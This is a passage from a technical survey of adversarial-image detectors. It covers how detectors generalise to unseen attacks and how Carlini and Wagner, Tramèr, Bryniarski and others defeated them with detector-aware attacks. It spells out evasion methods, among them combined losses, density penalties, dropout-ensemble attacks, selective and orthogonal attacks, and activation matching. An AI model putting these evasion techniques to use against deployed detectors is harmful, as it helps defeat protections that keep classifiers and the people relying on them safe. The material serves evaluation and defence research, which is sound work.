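An attack is unseen if the detector's training data included no images from it. An unseen attack may differ from the training attacks in almost everything or in one detail. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) trains on one adversarial patch and calls the others unseen, although they are also patches. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* separates "cross-attack" tests, where the attack changes, from "cross-domain" tests, where the dataset changes.

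The 2024 paper by Granese and colleagues uses a general result from learning theory to show why similarity matters:

error on the new attack ≤ error on known attacks + d + r.

Here d is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the known and new attacks assign to any set of images. The term r measures disagreement about which images count as adversarial, and is zero if the definition stays the same. If r is zero, the error on known attacks is 2% and d is 0.05, then the error on the new attack is at most 7%. But d can be as large as 2, and once it reaches 1 the bound is at least 100%, so the guarantee is useful only for new attacks that closely resemble known ones.

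### NeuroTrace's protocols

*NeuroTrace* (April 2026) turns each run of a classifier into a graph, whose nodes are groups of activations and whose connections come from the network's weights. A graph network then learns to separate clean runs from adversarial ones. The paper tests this detector on CIFAR-10 with three white-box attacks (FGSM, PGD and a version of APGD) and three black-box ones (Square Attack, SPSA and SIT). None of the attacks is designed to evade the detector.

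| Training attacks | Test attacks | Accuracy | Detection rate at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test attack only | Each of the six | 96.75–99.00 | 89.0–99.0 |
| All six | Each of the six | 99.75–100 | 100 |
| Three black-box | Each white-box attack | 96.67–100 | 96.67–100 |
| Three white-box | Each black-box attack | 98.33 | 93.33–100 |

Only the last two rows show results for unfamiliar attacks. The second row has the best results, but the detector had trained on every attack in it.

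The results on unfamiliar attacks are surprisingly good. A detector that had never seen FGSM classified every image in the FGSM test correctly, while the one trained on FGSM was 96.75% accurate. The small size of the test may partly explain this. The error rates in the last two rows are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 clean and 30 adversarial images per attack. With 30 clean images, a single false alarm is an FPR of 3.33%, so a 1% FPR allows none. Even if a detector catches all 30 adversarial images, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 90%.

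The attacks are also less varied than they appear from their labels. All six use an L∞ budget, and two of the black-box attacks still rely on gradients. SPSA estimates them from the classifier's outputs, and SIT takes them from a substitute model. *NeuroTrace* presents its budget of up to 0.3, about 77/255, as a stress test, but large changes are often easier for a detector to find than small ones. *NeuroTrace* includes no minimum-change attacks such as CW or DeepFool.

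### Other tests on unseen attacks

A detector may score low on a new attack because the attack is unfamiliar or because it is hard to detect. Krakover and colleagues' detector trains on no attacks, yet its AUROC was much lower on CW than on PGD. Researchers can isolate the effect of unfamiliarity by testing the same attack on a detector trained on it and on one trained on something else.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* reports tests of this kind. Its detector measures how strongly CLIP matches an image with a fixed set of general phrases, and how those matches change when the image is slightly altered. The table shows AUROC in per cent on CIFAR-10 for one version of CLIP. The Flow attack warps the image instead of adding noise.

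| Test attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CW | 99.59 | 90.35 |
| MI-FGSM | 98.58 | 95.07 |
| Flow | 99.91 | 96.60 |
| AutoAttack | 99.01 | 97.84 |

On CW, the chance that the detector rates a clean image as more suspicious than an adversarial one rises from 0.4% to 9.7%. Performance drops least on AutoAttack, which closely resembles PGD. Across three datasets and three versions of CLIP, the AUROC on unseen attacks never falls below 90%.

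Some of those scores are high because the attacks were easy to detect. The paper also tests a detector that uses only CLIP's highest class probability and needs no adversarial training data. On Tiny-ImageNet, with the same version of CLIP, this detector had an AUROC of at least 99.42% on all five attacks and beat the PGD-trained detector on every unseen one. On STL-10, another collection of photographs, its AUROC ranged from 62.62% to 88.20%, so the PGD-trained detector's scores of 92.30% to 98.52% there are more impressive.

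A new attack can also make a detector's threshold unsuitable even when the detector still ranks images almost as well as before. *FeatureLens* computes 51 measurements of an image's frequencies, edges and textures and passes them to a small classifier. One version, trained on CW, had an accuracy of 99.50% on CW and 86.17% on DAmageNet, the ready-made collection of adversarial images. Its AUROC on DAmageNet was still 99.19%, so most adversarial images scored above most clean ones, but the old threshold no longer separated them as well. If the clean images had changed, a defender could correct this by choosing a new threshold on them, but a defender could not tune the threshold to an attack that had not yet appeared.

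The averages in *FeatureLens* include a mixed test set that contains the training attack, so they don't measure performance on unseen attacks alone. Excluding the mixed set changes the average accuracy only slightly, from 94.60% to 94.82%.

The choice of training attack can affect results as much as the choice of detector, and a benchmark with only one training attack cannot measure this effect. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, the F1 score on TIPIM was 84.39% after training on FGSM, 89.02% after training on BIM, and about 94% after training on either of two other FGSM variants.

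Kaul and colleagues trained their detector on FGSM and PGD, then tested it on CW, Square Attack and two other attacks. Its accuracy ranged from 93.5% to 97.5%. The Mahalanobis detector caught 85% of Square Attack images but only 51% of CW images. Feature squeezing caught 99% of Square Attack images and 90% of CW images. Its accuracy on Square Attack was 94.5%, slightly higher than the 93.5% of Kaul and colleagues' detector.

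*Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) generates artificial noise for training instead of collecting more attacks. The method assumes that the noise patterns of different attacks are similar, so that a wide enough range of artificial patterns would cover attacks nobody has tried yet. The paper reports good results on unseen gradient-based, generative and physical attacks, but tests on a finite list cannot show that the method meets its aim of detecting "any unseen" attack of these kinds.

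## The 2017 test of ten detectors by attackers who know them

The tests so far varied the attacks, but the attacker knew nothing about the detector. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested detectors against attackers who knew about them. They took the ten methods described in the first seven papers on detecting adversarial images and got adversarial images past all ten.

### The ten methods

Three of the methods train a neural network on adversarial examples. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, retrain the classifier with an extra output class for adversarial images. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, train a separate network on the images. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, train a small network on the output of one of the classifier's internal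 layers.

Three more detectors use principal component analysis (PCA), which rewrites an image as a list of components, ordered from those that vary most across the training images to those that vary least. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* looks for unusual values in the last components. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2016) applies PCA to the classifier's internal layers and passes the results through a series of simple classifiers. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal keep only the first components and train the classifier on them.

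The last four detectors are a batch test from Grosse and colleagues that uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the two parts of KD+BU (kernel density and dropout uncertainty), and a blur that replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 square around it.

Two of the ten methods do not flag adversarial images. Bhagoji and colleagues wanted to make the classifier harder to fool, and Li and Li used blurring to recover the right label after their detector had flagged an image. Carlini and Wagner could still compare these two with the others by measuring how much each defence increased the L2 distance an attack needed.

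Carlini and Wagner used the targeted CW attack throughout, on an MNIST classifier with 99.4% accuracy and a CIFAR-10 classifier with 91.5%. Seven of the ten detectors had no public code, so they wrote their own versions of those seven.

### Why the order of the attackers matters

The test begins with an attacker who does not know the detector exists, then uses one who knows it completely, and ends with one who has to train a substitute for it. A detector that misses the first attacker's images needs no further testing, because a better-informed attacker can submit the same images.

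An attacker who has only a substitute detector faces a harder task than one who has the real detector, so if the fully informed attack fails, the substitute attack should fail too. A transfer test is therefore informative only if the detector catches the attack made by someone unaware of it but misses the fully informed attack. In that case, the test shows whether the attacker needed the real detector.

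This reasoning has limits because few detectors fail or succeed completely, so someone has to decide which detection rate counts as a failure. A fully informed attack may also fail because the attacker designed it badly, in which case a better one could still succeed. Carlini and Wagner's own first attack on dropout uncertainty failed for this reason.

### Results against attackers who ignore the detector

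The table shows how nine of the ten methods did against the CW attack. It omits Bhagoji and colleagues' dimensionality reduction because Carlini and Wagner tested that method only against an informed attacker.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output class | 98.5% caught | 70% caught at 40% FPR |
| Separate network | 98% accuracy | 70% caught at 40% FPR |
| Network on an internal layer | Not reported | 81% caught at 28% FPR |
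| PCA of the image | Detects the attack | No detectable difference |
| PCA of internal layers, first stage | 62% caught at 37% FPR | 56% caught at 40% FPR |
| MMD batch test | No alarm with 100 images | No alarm with 10,000 images |
| Kernel density | Detects the attack | Does not detect it |
| Dropout uncertainty | 75% caught | 95% caught |
| Blur | 80% no longer misclassified | Not reported |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that six of the ten methods were much less effective than people had believed, even against an attacker who ignored the detector. The two networks in the top rows did well on MNIST, but neither paper had claimed its method would work on CIFAR-10.

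The detector of Metzen and colleagues caught 99% of images from FGSM and JSMA, compared with 81% from CW at an FPR of 28%. In the earlier example of 10,000 images with 100 attacks among them, the CW result would mean about 2,770 false alarms for 81 attacks caught. The drop from the original results is smaller than it appears from these figures, because Metzen and colleagues reported accuracy on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. The detector's accuracy was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and the CW result is 76.5% by the same measure. Carlini and Wagner found this detector hard to train and reported results for the best version they obtained.

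Carlini and Wagner report that the complete series of classifiers designed by Li and Li flagged 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images. These figures seem to come from a misreading. Carlini and Wagner describe a series that rejects an image if any stage flags it. In Li and Li's design, an image passes as soon as one stage classifies it as normal, so the series rejects only images that every stage flags.

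Suppose there are five independent stages, each with a 40% FPR and a 60% detection rate. If one flag is enough to reject an image, the series rejects 92% of clean images. If all five stages must agree, it rejects only 1% of clean images but catches only 8% of adversarial ones. Unless the later stages are much better than the first, the detector is weak against CW under either rule.

The MMD test's failure also depends on how the test is set up. Grosse and colleagues had found that 50 FGSM images of MNIST digits were enough to trigger an alarm in all 200 trials. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, including CW, and confirmed that it failed. They blame the Gaussian kernel, the formula that scores how similar two images are, and its untuned bandwidth. When they compared the images'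 features in a trained classifier and tuned the kernel for test power, the test detected adversarial images.

Gao and colleagues add that the older test assumes independent images. An attacker who makes several adversarial versions of one photograph breaks that assumption, which can push the false alarm rate above its target. Their results are consistent with Carlini and Wagner, who had ruled out statistical tests only "without significant modification".

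### Attacking the classifier and detector as one function

Carlini and Wagner combine the informed attacker's two aims in a function G that works like a classifier with one additional class, "adversarial". Let Z(x)ᵢ be the classifier's logit for class i, N the number of ordinary classes, and D(x) the detector's raw output, which is positive when it flags the image. Then

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for the ordinary classes i = 1, …, N,

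G(x)ᵢ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ for the additional class i = N + 1.

If the largest logit is positive, the additional class scores highest when D(x) is positive, and an ordinary class scores highest when D(x) is negative. The attacker runs the CW attack on G with an ordinary class as the target, so every success fools both the classifier and the detector.

Suppose an altered photograph of a truck has a logit of 8 for "truck" and 10 for "frog", and the detector's output is 0.5. The additional class scores 1.5 × 10 = 15, so G outputs "adversarial" and the attack continues. If further changes lower the detector's output to −0.1 without changing the logits, the additional class scores 9, G outputs "frog" and the attack succeeds.

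Multiplying by the largest logit keeps the extra score on the same scale as the others. This matters because no value of the CW attack's constant c works well if the loss varies by several orders of magnitude.

### Success rates and added distortion

A detector can still have some value even if an informed attack succeeds on every image, provided the attack has to make changes large enough for people to notice. Carlini and Wagner therefore report both the success rate and the average L2 distance. Against Grosse and colleagues' extra output class, the attack succeeded on every MNIST image with an average distance of 2.26, compared with 2.05 for the undefended classifier. The table compares the distances for the methods they attacked this way.

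| Method | Dataset | Distance without the defence | Distance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network on an internal layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Blur | MNIST | 2.05 | No increase |

The 34% increase for the detector on an internal layer is small in absolute terms. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.227 on CIFAR-10 is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 1 on the scale from 0 to 255. The blur doesn't help because averaging 3 × 3 squares is the same as adding a layer to the network, which the attacker can include when computing gradients.

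Dimensionality reduction shows why the choice of baseline matters. Fooling the best version, which kept 25 components, required changes to the image nearly three times as large as fooling the version that kept all 784. But both used a simple type of network, and almost any ordinary convolutional network with no defence was harder to fool than the best of the 26 versions Carlini and Wagner trained. Limiting a convolutional network to the first components made it no harder to fool.

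Several designers had already tried informed attacks on their own detectors. Grosse and colleagues computed FGSM images directly on the retrained network, which flagged 99.9% of them at about the perturbation budget it had trained on. But FGSM only pushes an image away from its correct label, so the image can land in the network's "adversarial" class and be detected, whereas a targeted CW attack has to produce an image that the network assigns to an ordinary class. In a later footnote, Grosse and colleagues accept that such attacks defeat their method, but note that the attacks need more computation.

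Gong and colleagues reported that adversarial images were difficult to disguise from their network, which was over 99% accurate. The attack on G disguised all of them at a distance of 2.31.

Metzen and colleagues had built an attack in which each step combines a move against the classifier, weighted by 1 − σ, with a move against the detector, weighted by σ. At σ = 0.3 and 0.4, their detector did little better than guessing, while the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%. They then trained a hardened detector on such attacks, generating new ones during training, and its accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ.

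Carlini and Wagner say they trained their copy the same way as Gong and colleagues' network, on a fixed set of adversarial examples, so their result does not directly cover the hardened version. But the 70% figure is weak evidence of security, because the attack behind it could change each colour value by only 1 on the scale from 0 to 255.

Li and Li had designed their detector with informed attackers in mind. They dropped an earlier detector with over 99% accuracy because an attacker who knew of it could remove the traces it relied on. Its replacement uses statistics such as maximum values and percentiles, which they expected to block gradient-based attacks. This protection made no difference because the detector already struggled to tell clean images from CW images made without knowledge of it.

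### Kernel density

On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals, whereas the detector assumes they have a lower one. In the classifier's last hidden layer, a truck image altered to be classified as a frog was usually closer to the training images of frogs than the original was to those of trucks. An attacker could therefore get past the density measure without knowing about it.

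Feinman and colleagues had found the reverse on the same dataset, where 92.4% of their CW images had a lower density than the originals. They used the L0 version of the attack, which alters few pixels, and a 12-layer classifier with 82.6% accuracy. Carlini and Wagner used the L2 version and a more accurate classifier. Nobody has tested the effects of these two differences separately. Whatever the cause, a detector that flags low density will miss images whose density has risen, and flagging high density instead would miss the images in Feinman's paper whose density fell.

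Kernel density did detect the unaware attack on MNIST, so Carlini and Wagner added a density penalty to the attack. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + max(−log KD(x′) − m, 0)),

where ℓ is the usual CW loss and m is the median of −log KD over the training images. The penalty disappears once the altered image has a higher density than half of the training images. The attack first finds an image that fools the classifier, then starts from that image and raises its density. Working in two phases allows a different value of c for each.

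The attack reached a distance of 3.81, at which people begin to notice the changes. This was the largest increase for any of the methods on MNIST, but kernel density was useless on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner suggest that kernel density amounts to comparing an image with its nearest neighbours among the training images, which was already known to work well on MNIST.

### Dropout uncertainty

Dropout uncertainty caught 95% of the CIFAR-10 attacks made without knowledge of the detector, the highest rate in the table for those attacks. On MNIST it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images with a false positive rate below 1%, and 75% of CW images.

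The first informed attack used G, with U(x) − τ in place of the detector's output, where U is the uncertainty and τ is the threshold for flagging an image. The detector still caught 60% of the images because the scale of the loss varied too much for any single value of c to work. U comes from the classifier's probabilities, which hardly change while the classifier is confident and change quickly near a decision boundary.

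The corrected attack makes K copies of the classifier, each with a different fixed set of units switched off. It minimises the size of the change plus c times the sum of the CW losses over all the copies, without using U. Suppose the target class, "frog", leads by 2 in one copy and trails "truck" by 1 in another. With κ = 0, the losses are 0 and 1, so the attack keeps pushing the second copy towards "frog". When every copy answers "frog", a new random selection of units will very probably give the same answer, and the uncertainty will be low.

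This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The average L2 distance was 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10, about five times the distance without the defence. Carlini and Wagner call dropout the only one of the ten defences they did not completely break, but they describe the CIFAR-10 changes as still imperceptible. Benchmarks routinely allow changes of that size. An L∞ budget of 8/255 permits an L2 distance of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10, although some individual values in the CW images may have changed by more than 8/255.

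These results are only indirect evidence about the complete KD+BU detector. An image that passes both halves separately must be at least as far from the original as the harder half requires. But the complete detector adds the two measurements into one score, so a very good value on one could make up for a poor value on the other.

The two halves of the detector may also be harder to fool together. When Feinman and colleagues ran BIM well past the decision boundary on CIFAR-10, only 4% of the images had higher uncertainty than their originals, but 98.8% had lower density. Pushing an image deep into the wrong class to reduce its uncertainty could therefore make it easier to detect by its density. How much this helps would depend on the classifier and the attack, because density rose for most images in the 2017 test.

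### The border pixels of MNIST

The PCA detector in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* measures the variance of an image's last principal components. The paper reported that, for every FGSM image on MNIST, this variance was more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average for clean images. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that adversarial digits differ from clean ones in these components, then looked for the reason.

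MNIST digits sit in the middle of a 28 × 28 frame, so the pixels along the border are almost always exactly 0. The last principal components consist mainly of these pixels, and the final 74 of the 784 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. Attacks that spread small changes over the whole image make the border pixels slightly positive. The detector also divides each component by its standard deviation, which turns a tiny change in a nearly constant component into a huge number and probably explains the figure of 10 billion.

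The detector was responding to a peculiarity of MNIST, and an attacker can evade it by leaving the image border alone. Carlini and Wagner restricted their attack to the first principal components of each image, and the detector missed the resulting adversarial images.

The informed attack in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* had required the variance of the last components to stay within one standard deviation of the clean average, and it had found no adversarial digits. On MNIST that range is so narrow that almost any change to a border pixel would push the variance outside it, which may be why the search failed. An attack that cannot alter the last components avoids this problem because their variance stays the same.

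On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images, and concluded that the detector works only on MNIST. This conclusion goes further than their evidence. The original paper had reported an AUROC on CIFAR-10 of 100% for FGSM and 92.8% for an iterative attack. CW makes much smaller changes than FGSM does at a step size of 10/255, so the detector may detect only large changes.

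### Recommendations for later tests

Carlini and Wagner advise researchers to report both detection and false positive rates and to test on more than MNIST. They found that methods tested only on MNIST often had no accurate classifier for CIFAR-10, failed to detect even FGSM on it, or were easier to defeat there with stronger attacks. They considered CIFAR-10 demanding enough in 2017 but expected that better defences would need testing on harder datasets such as ImageNet. They also ask researchers to publish their code so that others can attack the original detector rather than a reconstruction.

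Carlini and Wagner recommend testing detectors with strong iterative attacks and accept FGSM and JSMA only as a first check. FGSM's inventors designed it to show that neural networks behave almost linearly, not to produce the best possible adversarial images.

The paper's most demanding recommendation is to show that an informed attack fails. The researcher should write a differentiable function that is lowest when an image fools the classifier and passes the detector, then use a strong attack to minimize it. Most of the comparisons described so far, including recent ones, would not meet this standard because their attackers ignore the detector. A detector that meets the standard can still be vulnerable. The first attack on dropout uncertainty followed the same procedure and left the detector with a 60% detection rate, which an attack with a better objective then eliminated.

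## Later white-box tests and the problem of weak attacks

In 2017, almost no paper that proposed a defence tested it with an attack designed for that defence. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from leading machine-learning conferences, including several detectors, and got past every one. Almost all of the original papers had included attacks adapted to the defence, but those attacks were too weak.

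Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for their attacks. Many of the defence papers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the designers of the remaining one did not reply.

When a weak attack fails, as Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout uncertainty did, the detector looks stronger than it is.

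### Weighted sums and wasted budget

Most detector-aware attacks add their two goals, fooling the classifier and passing the detector, into a single loss and minimise it:

ℓ(x′) + λ · D(x′).

Here ℓ is low when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, D is the detector's output, which is positive when the detector flags the image, and λ is a weight. The sum can be low even when one part is not. Bryniarski and colleagues call it "perturbation waste" when an attack goes much further than it needs to on one goal and still misses the other.

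Suppose an attacker can alter a photograph of a truck in only one way, by an amount a between −1 and 1. The classifier's score for "truck" leads its score for "frog" by 0.5 − a, so the answer becomes "frog" once a exceeds 0.5. The detector's output is 1.5a − 1, so it flags the image once a exceeds 0.67. Any value between 0.5 and 0.67 fools both. The weighted sum is

(0.5 − a) + λ(1.5a − 1) = 0.5 − λ + (1.5λ − 1)a.

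If λ is below 2/3, the sum is lowest at a = 1, where the classifier labels the image "frog" but the detector flags it. If λ is above 2/3, the sum is lowest at a = −1, where the image passes the detector easily but the classifier still labels it "truck". At exactly 2/3, the sum is the same everywhere, so the attack has no gradient to follow. A researcher could try a hundred values of λ and conclude that the detector stops every attack.

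Real losses are curved, so some weights may work, but the attacker does not know which ones in advance. Bryniarski and colleagues also point out that a weight that is right near the end of the search may send the attack the wrong way at the start, and that in the worst case no single weight works throughout.

Their selective attack works on one goal at a time instead of adding the goals together. It changes the image until the classifier gives the chosen label, then works on the detector, and returns to the classifier if the label changes back. In the example, steps of 0.1 from a = 0 reach 0.6, where the classifier's label is "frog" and the detector's output is −0.1.

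Their orthogonal attack also tries to prevent each step from undoing the last one. Suppose an image has two values, the best direction for fooling the classifier is (2, 1), and the best direction for evading the detector is (−1, 0). A step along (2, 1) would make the image easier to detect. The attack removes the part that affects the detector and steps along (0, 1) instead, which still helps fool the classifier and, if the step is small, barely changes the detector's output.

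### Unusable gradients and unsuitable losses

An attack can also fail because the gradient contains no useful information, a problem known as gradient masking. Suppose a detector rounds pixel values to multiples of 32. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so a small change doesn't affect the output and the gradient is zero. The attack stalls even if a larger change would get past the detector. Attackers commonly keep the rounding when computing the detector's output but ignore it when computing the gradient. If a detector makes random choices, as KD+BU does with dropout, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

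Some defences mask gradients on purpose. k-Winners-Take-All, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept and make the classifier's output jump, so its gradient poorly predicts the effect of a slightly larger change.

Tramèr and colleagues found a deeper problem in many tests, where the attack's loss did not measure its success. Suppose a detector rejects an image if either of two measurements exceeds 1, and the attack minimises their sum. Measurements of 0 and 1.5 have a lower sum than 0.9 and 0.9, so even a perfect search would choose the first pair, which the detector rejects, over the second, which it accepts.

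An attacker can avoid such problems by picking an unaltered photograph from another class and changing the original image until its activations in one of the classifier's layers match those of the photograph. Tramèr and colleagues found this effective against many detectors. It can defeat kernel density, for example, because the density depends only on the last hidden layer and the predicted class. If a truck image exactly matches a clean frog photograph in that layer, it also has the same density. The attacker never has to compute the density or choose a weight for it.

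### Re-tests of four published detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tried their two attacks on four detectors that nobody had yet broken:

- Honeypot trains the classifier with hidden patterns that attract attacks, then flags images whose activations resemble those the patterns produce.
- Dense Layer Analysis (DLA) trains a second network on the classifier's activations.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the classifier with a second one that first transforms the image, because adversarial images should be more sensitive to such a change.
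- SPAM, which comes from research on finding messages hidden in images, looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels.

The table gives the percentage of attacks that produced a randomly chosen wrong label and passed the detector, with an L∞ budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. The SPAM test used ImageNet, and the others used CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Earlier result | Orthogonal, 5% FPR | Selective, 5% FPR | Better of the two, 50% FPR |
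|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2 | 100 | 99.8 | 93 |
| DLA | At most 13 | 37.4 | 83 | 44.1 |
| SID | At most 9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 76.6 |
| SPAM | 3 | 98.8 | Not run | 54 |

With a perturbation budget of about 8/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%, at least one of the attacks succeeded every time on each detector. Even at a false-positive rate of 50%, between 62% and 98% of attacks succeeded.

The choice of attack mattered most for DLA. A researcher who ran only the orthogonal version would have measured an attack success rate of 37%, less than half that of the selective version. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their method to new detectors without adapting it.

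Avoiding waste may explain only part of the increases over the earlier results. DLA's designers had used five standard attacks, so some of the increase may come from the new attacker's knowledge of the detector. Bryniarski and colleagues do not report an ordinary weighted-sum attack on the same four detectors, which would have isolated the effect of the new method.

The designers' code for SPAM was in MATLAB, and Bryniarski and colleagues rewrote the detector in another programming framework. They kept the pixel statistics but replaced the original set of classifiers with a small neural network. They also left out a second, more complex set of statistics, expecting it to add little. Their result is therefore strong evidence against the basic statistics, but less direct evidence against the complete published detector. For the other three detectors, they used the designers' own code and trained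 models, and the designers of Honeypot and DLA confirmed that the new images evaded their detectors.

### A detector with two conflicting tests

Yu and colleagues designed their detector's two tests to be hard for an adversarial image to pass together. The first adds random noise to the image and measures how much the classifier's probabilities change. They should change a lot for an adversarial image just past the decision boundary. The second runs an attack on the image and counts the steps needed to change its label. Natural images need only a few steps, so a high count suggests an adversarial image. An attacker who pushes the image deep into the wrong class to pass the first test should therefore fail the second.

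Yu and colleagues tested the detector against attackers who knew about it and attackers who did not. Their best-known figures are hard to compare because the two tests used different false positive rates (FPRs) and perturbation budgets. The detector caught 97.6% of PGD images on ImageNet when the attacker was unaware of it, at 5% FPR and a budget of 0.03. It caught at least 49% of images when the attacker knew about it, at 20% FPR and a budget of 0.1. The table compares detection rates at the same budget (0.1) and FPR (10%), using the lowest rate among the detector-aware attacks.

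| Detector | Attack | Detector-unaware | Detector-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | PGD | 91.5% | 26.4% |
| Yu and colleagues | CW | 67.8% | 48.2% |
| Feature squeezing | PGD | 67.2% | 0.2% |
| Feature squeezing | CW | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The new detector did much better than feature squeezing against informed attackers, even with a perturbation budget of 0.1, more than three times the usual 8/255. Yu and colleagues did not claim that it could withstand every attack.

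Their attack had several of the weaknesses described above. It minimised a weighted sum of four losses, with the weight set to fool the classifier almost every time. The detector's second test counts steps, which gives no usable gradient, so the attack instead optimised for a label change after a single step, which is related to the step count but not the same.

The results also depended heavily on the attack's step size. On CIFAR-10, at a 10% false-positive rate, the detector caught 96.6% of PGD images at a step size of 0.001, 90.9% at 0.01 and 18.7% at 0.1. Testing only the smallest step size would have made the defence look almost perfect. On ImageNet, many images failed the noise test when steps were small, and many failed the step-count test when steps were large. Yu and colleagues took this as evidence that the tests conflict, but an attack that wasted part of its budget would produce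 the same pattern.

This detector is one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues bypassed. They list it as an example of several testing problems, including a loss that did not properly measure success. The conflict between the two tests made the attack harder to design but did not stop it.

### KD+BU under a joint attack

Yu and colleagues also tested KD+BU on CIFAR-10 with both of its measurements, density and uncertainty, which Carlini and Wagner had not done in 2017. Yu's group set a threshold on each measurement instead of combining the two through a logistic regression, and the attack had a separate loss term for each.

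At a 10% false positive rate, this version caught 58.7% of images from attackers who ignored it, 9.0% of detector-aware PGD images and 0.9% of detector-aware CW images. Flagging images at random would have caught 10%. Using density and uncertainty together gave almost no protection against detector-aware attacks, at least with a budget of 0.1. The published detector weighs the two measurements differently, but an attacker who can bring both into the normal range should easily evade a weighted combination of them.

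### BEYOND and conflicting gradients

He et al. make a similar argument for BEYOND, which compares an image with 50 altered copies of itself. They expect an attacker to need a large change to get the copies mislabelled, but a small one to keep the copies' internal representations close to the original's. The gradients for these two goals should then cancel out.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, BEYOND caught 82.8% of PGD images made without targeting the detector, at a 5% false positive rate, so at most 17.2% of those attacks could succeed. Against the orthogonal attack, He and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 88.38% at a budget of 0.01 and 13.8% at 8/255, which implies that about 86% of attacks succeeded at the larger budget.

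Robust accuracy here seems to mean 100% minus the attack success rate, because the figures He and colleagues give for the four older detectors equal 100% minus the success rates in Bryniarski and colleagues' results. Unlike robust accuracy with detection as defined earlier, this measure does not penalise rejecting clean images. BEYOND's figure at 8/255 therefore rises from 13.8% to 48.2% when the FPR goes from 5% to 50%, although the system then rejects half of all clean images.

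The 88.38% at the smaller budget is a good result, but it comes from the orthogonal attack, which was much weaker against DLA than the selective attack. In the same comparison, DLA has a robust accuracy of 62.6%, which the selective attack would lower to 17%.

He and colleagues support their argument by counting how often the gradients for the two goals conflict. With a step size of 0.01, they conflicted between 48.5% and 55.7% of the time, depending on the budget. If the count compares the signs of the gradients at each pixel, two unrelated gradients would conflict about half the time, so these figures suggest that the goals are largely independent, not opposed. Even complete conflict would not prove that the detector is secure. In the truck example, every change that helps against the classifier makes the image more suspicious, yet values between 0.5 and 0.67 fool both the classifier and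 the detector.

### Signs of a failed attack

Some results are impossible if an attack is working properly, so they can reveal a weak test without a better attack. For instance, a larger budget should never reduce the best attack's success, since every image allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed. With a large enough budget, the attack should also succeed on nearly every image. He et al. apply this second check to BEYOND, find that large changes do get past the detector, and conclude that BEYOND does not rely on gradient masking. But passing the check does not prove that an attack is strong, since an attack that succeeds at large budgets may still miss images at small ones.

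An attacker who knows about the detector should succeed at least as often as one who doesn't, because both can use the same images. BEYOND's results with adversarially trained classifiers look doubtful by this standard. Robust accuracy was 94.5% under the orthogonal attack at 8/255, which takes the detector into account, but only 81.3% to 84.4% under AutoAttack, which ignores it. Scoring may explain part of the gap, because Bryniarski and colleagues' success rate counts only one chosen wrong label. Unless scoring explains all of it, the 94.5% overstates how well the system resists an informed attacker.

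Other checks compare different ways of running the attack. If changing the step size lowers the detection rate from 97% to 19%, the first setting was clearly poor, and others may work better than the second. It is also useful to compare against attacks that use no gradients, which Tramèr and colleagues found sometimes did better than gradient attacks when a loss was hard to differentiate.

Plots of the loss during an attack are harder to interpret, because a loss that stops falling may mean either that no suitable image exists or that the search is stuck.

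### Training detectors on detector-aware attacks

If a detector fails against informed attackers, its designer can train it on adversarial images made to evade it, as Metzen and colleagues tried in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues warn that this helps only if the training attack is strong, because a model trained on a weak attack will not resist a better one. They cite asymmetrical adversarial training, a 2020 method that trains detectors against attacks aimed at them, as one example of this problem.

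Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, used the orthogonal attack for training. They began with six detectors trained on ordinary PGD images, all of which had an AUROC of 100% on PGD images from CIFAR-10, SVHN and a 50-class subset of ImageNet. On detector-aware images, the average AUROC was about 13% on CIFAR-10 and close to zero on the other two datasets. After retraining, the averages rose to at least 98%, and no more than 6% of attacks succeeded at 5% FPR with a budget of 16/255.

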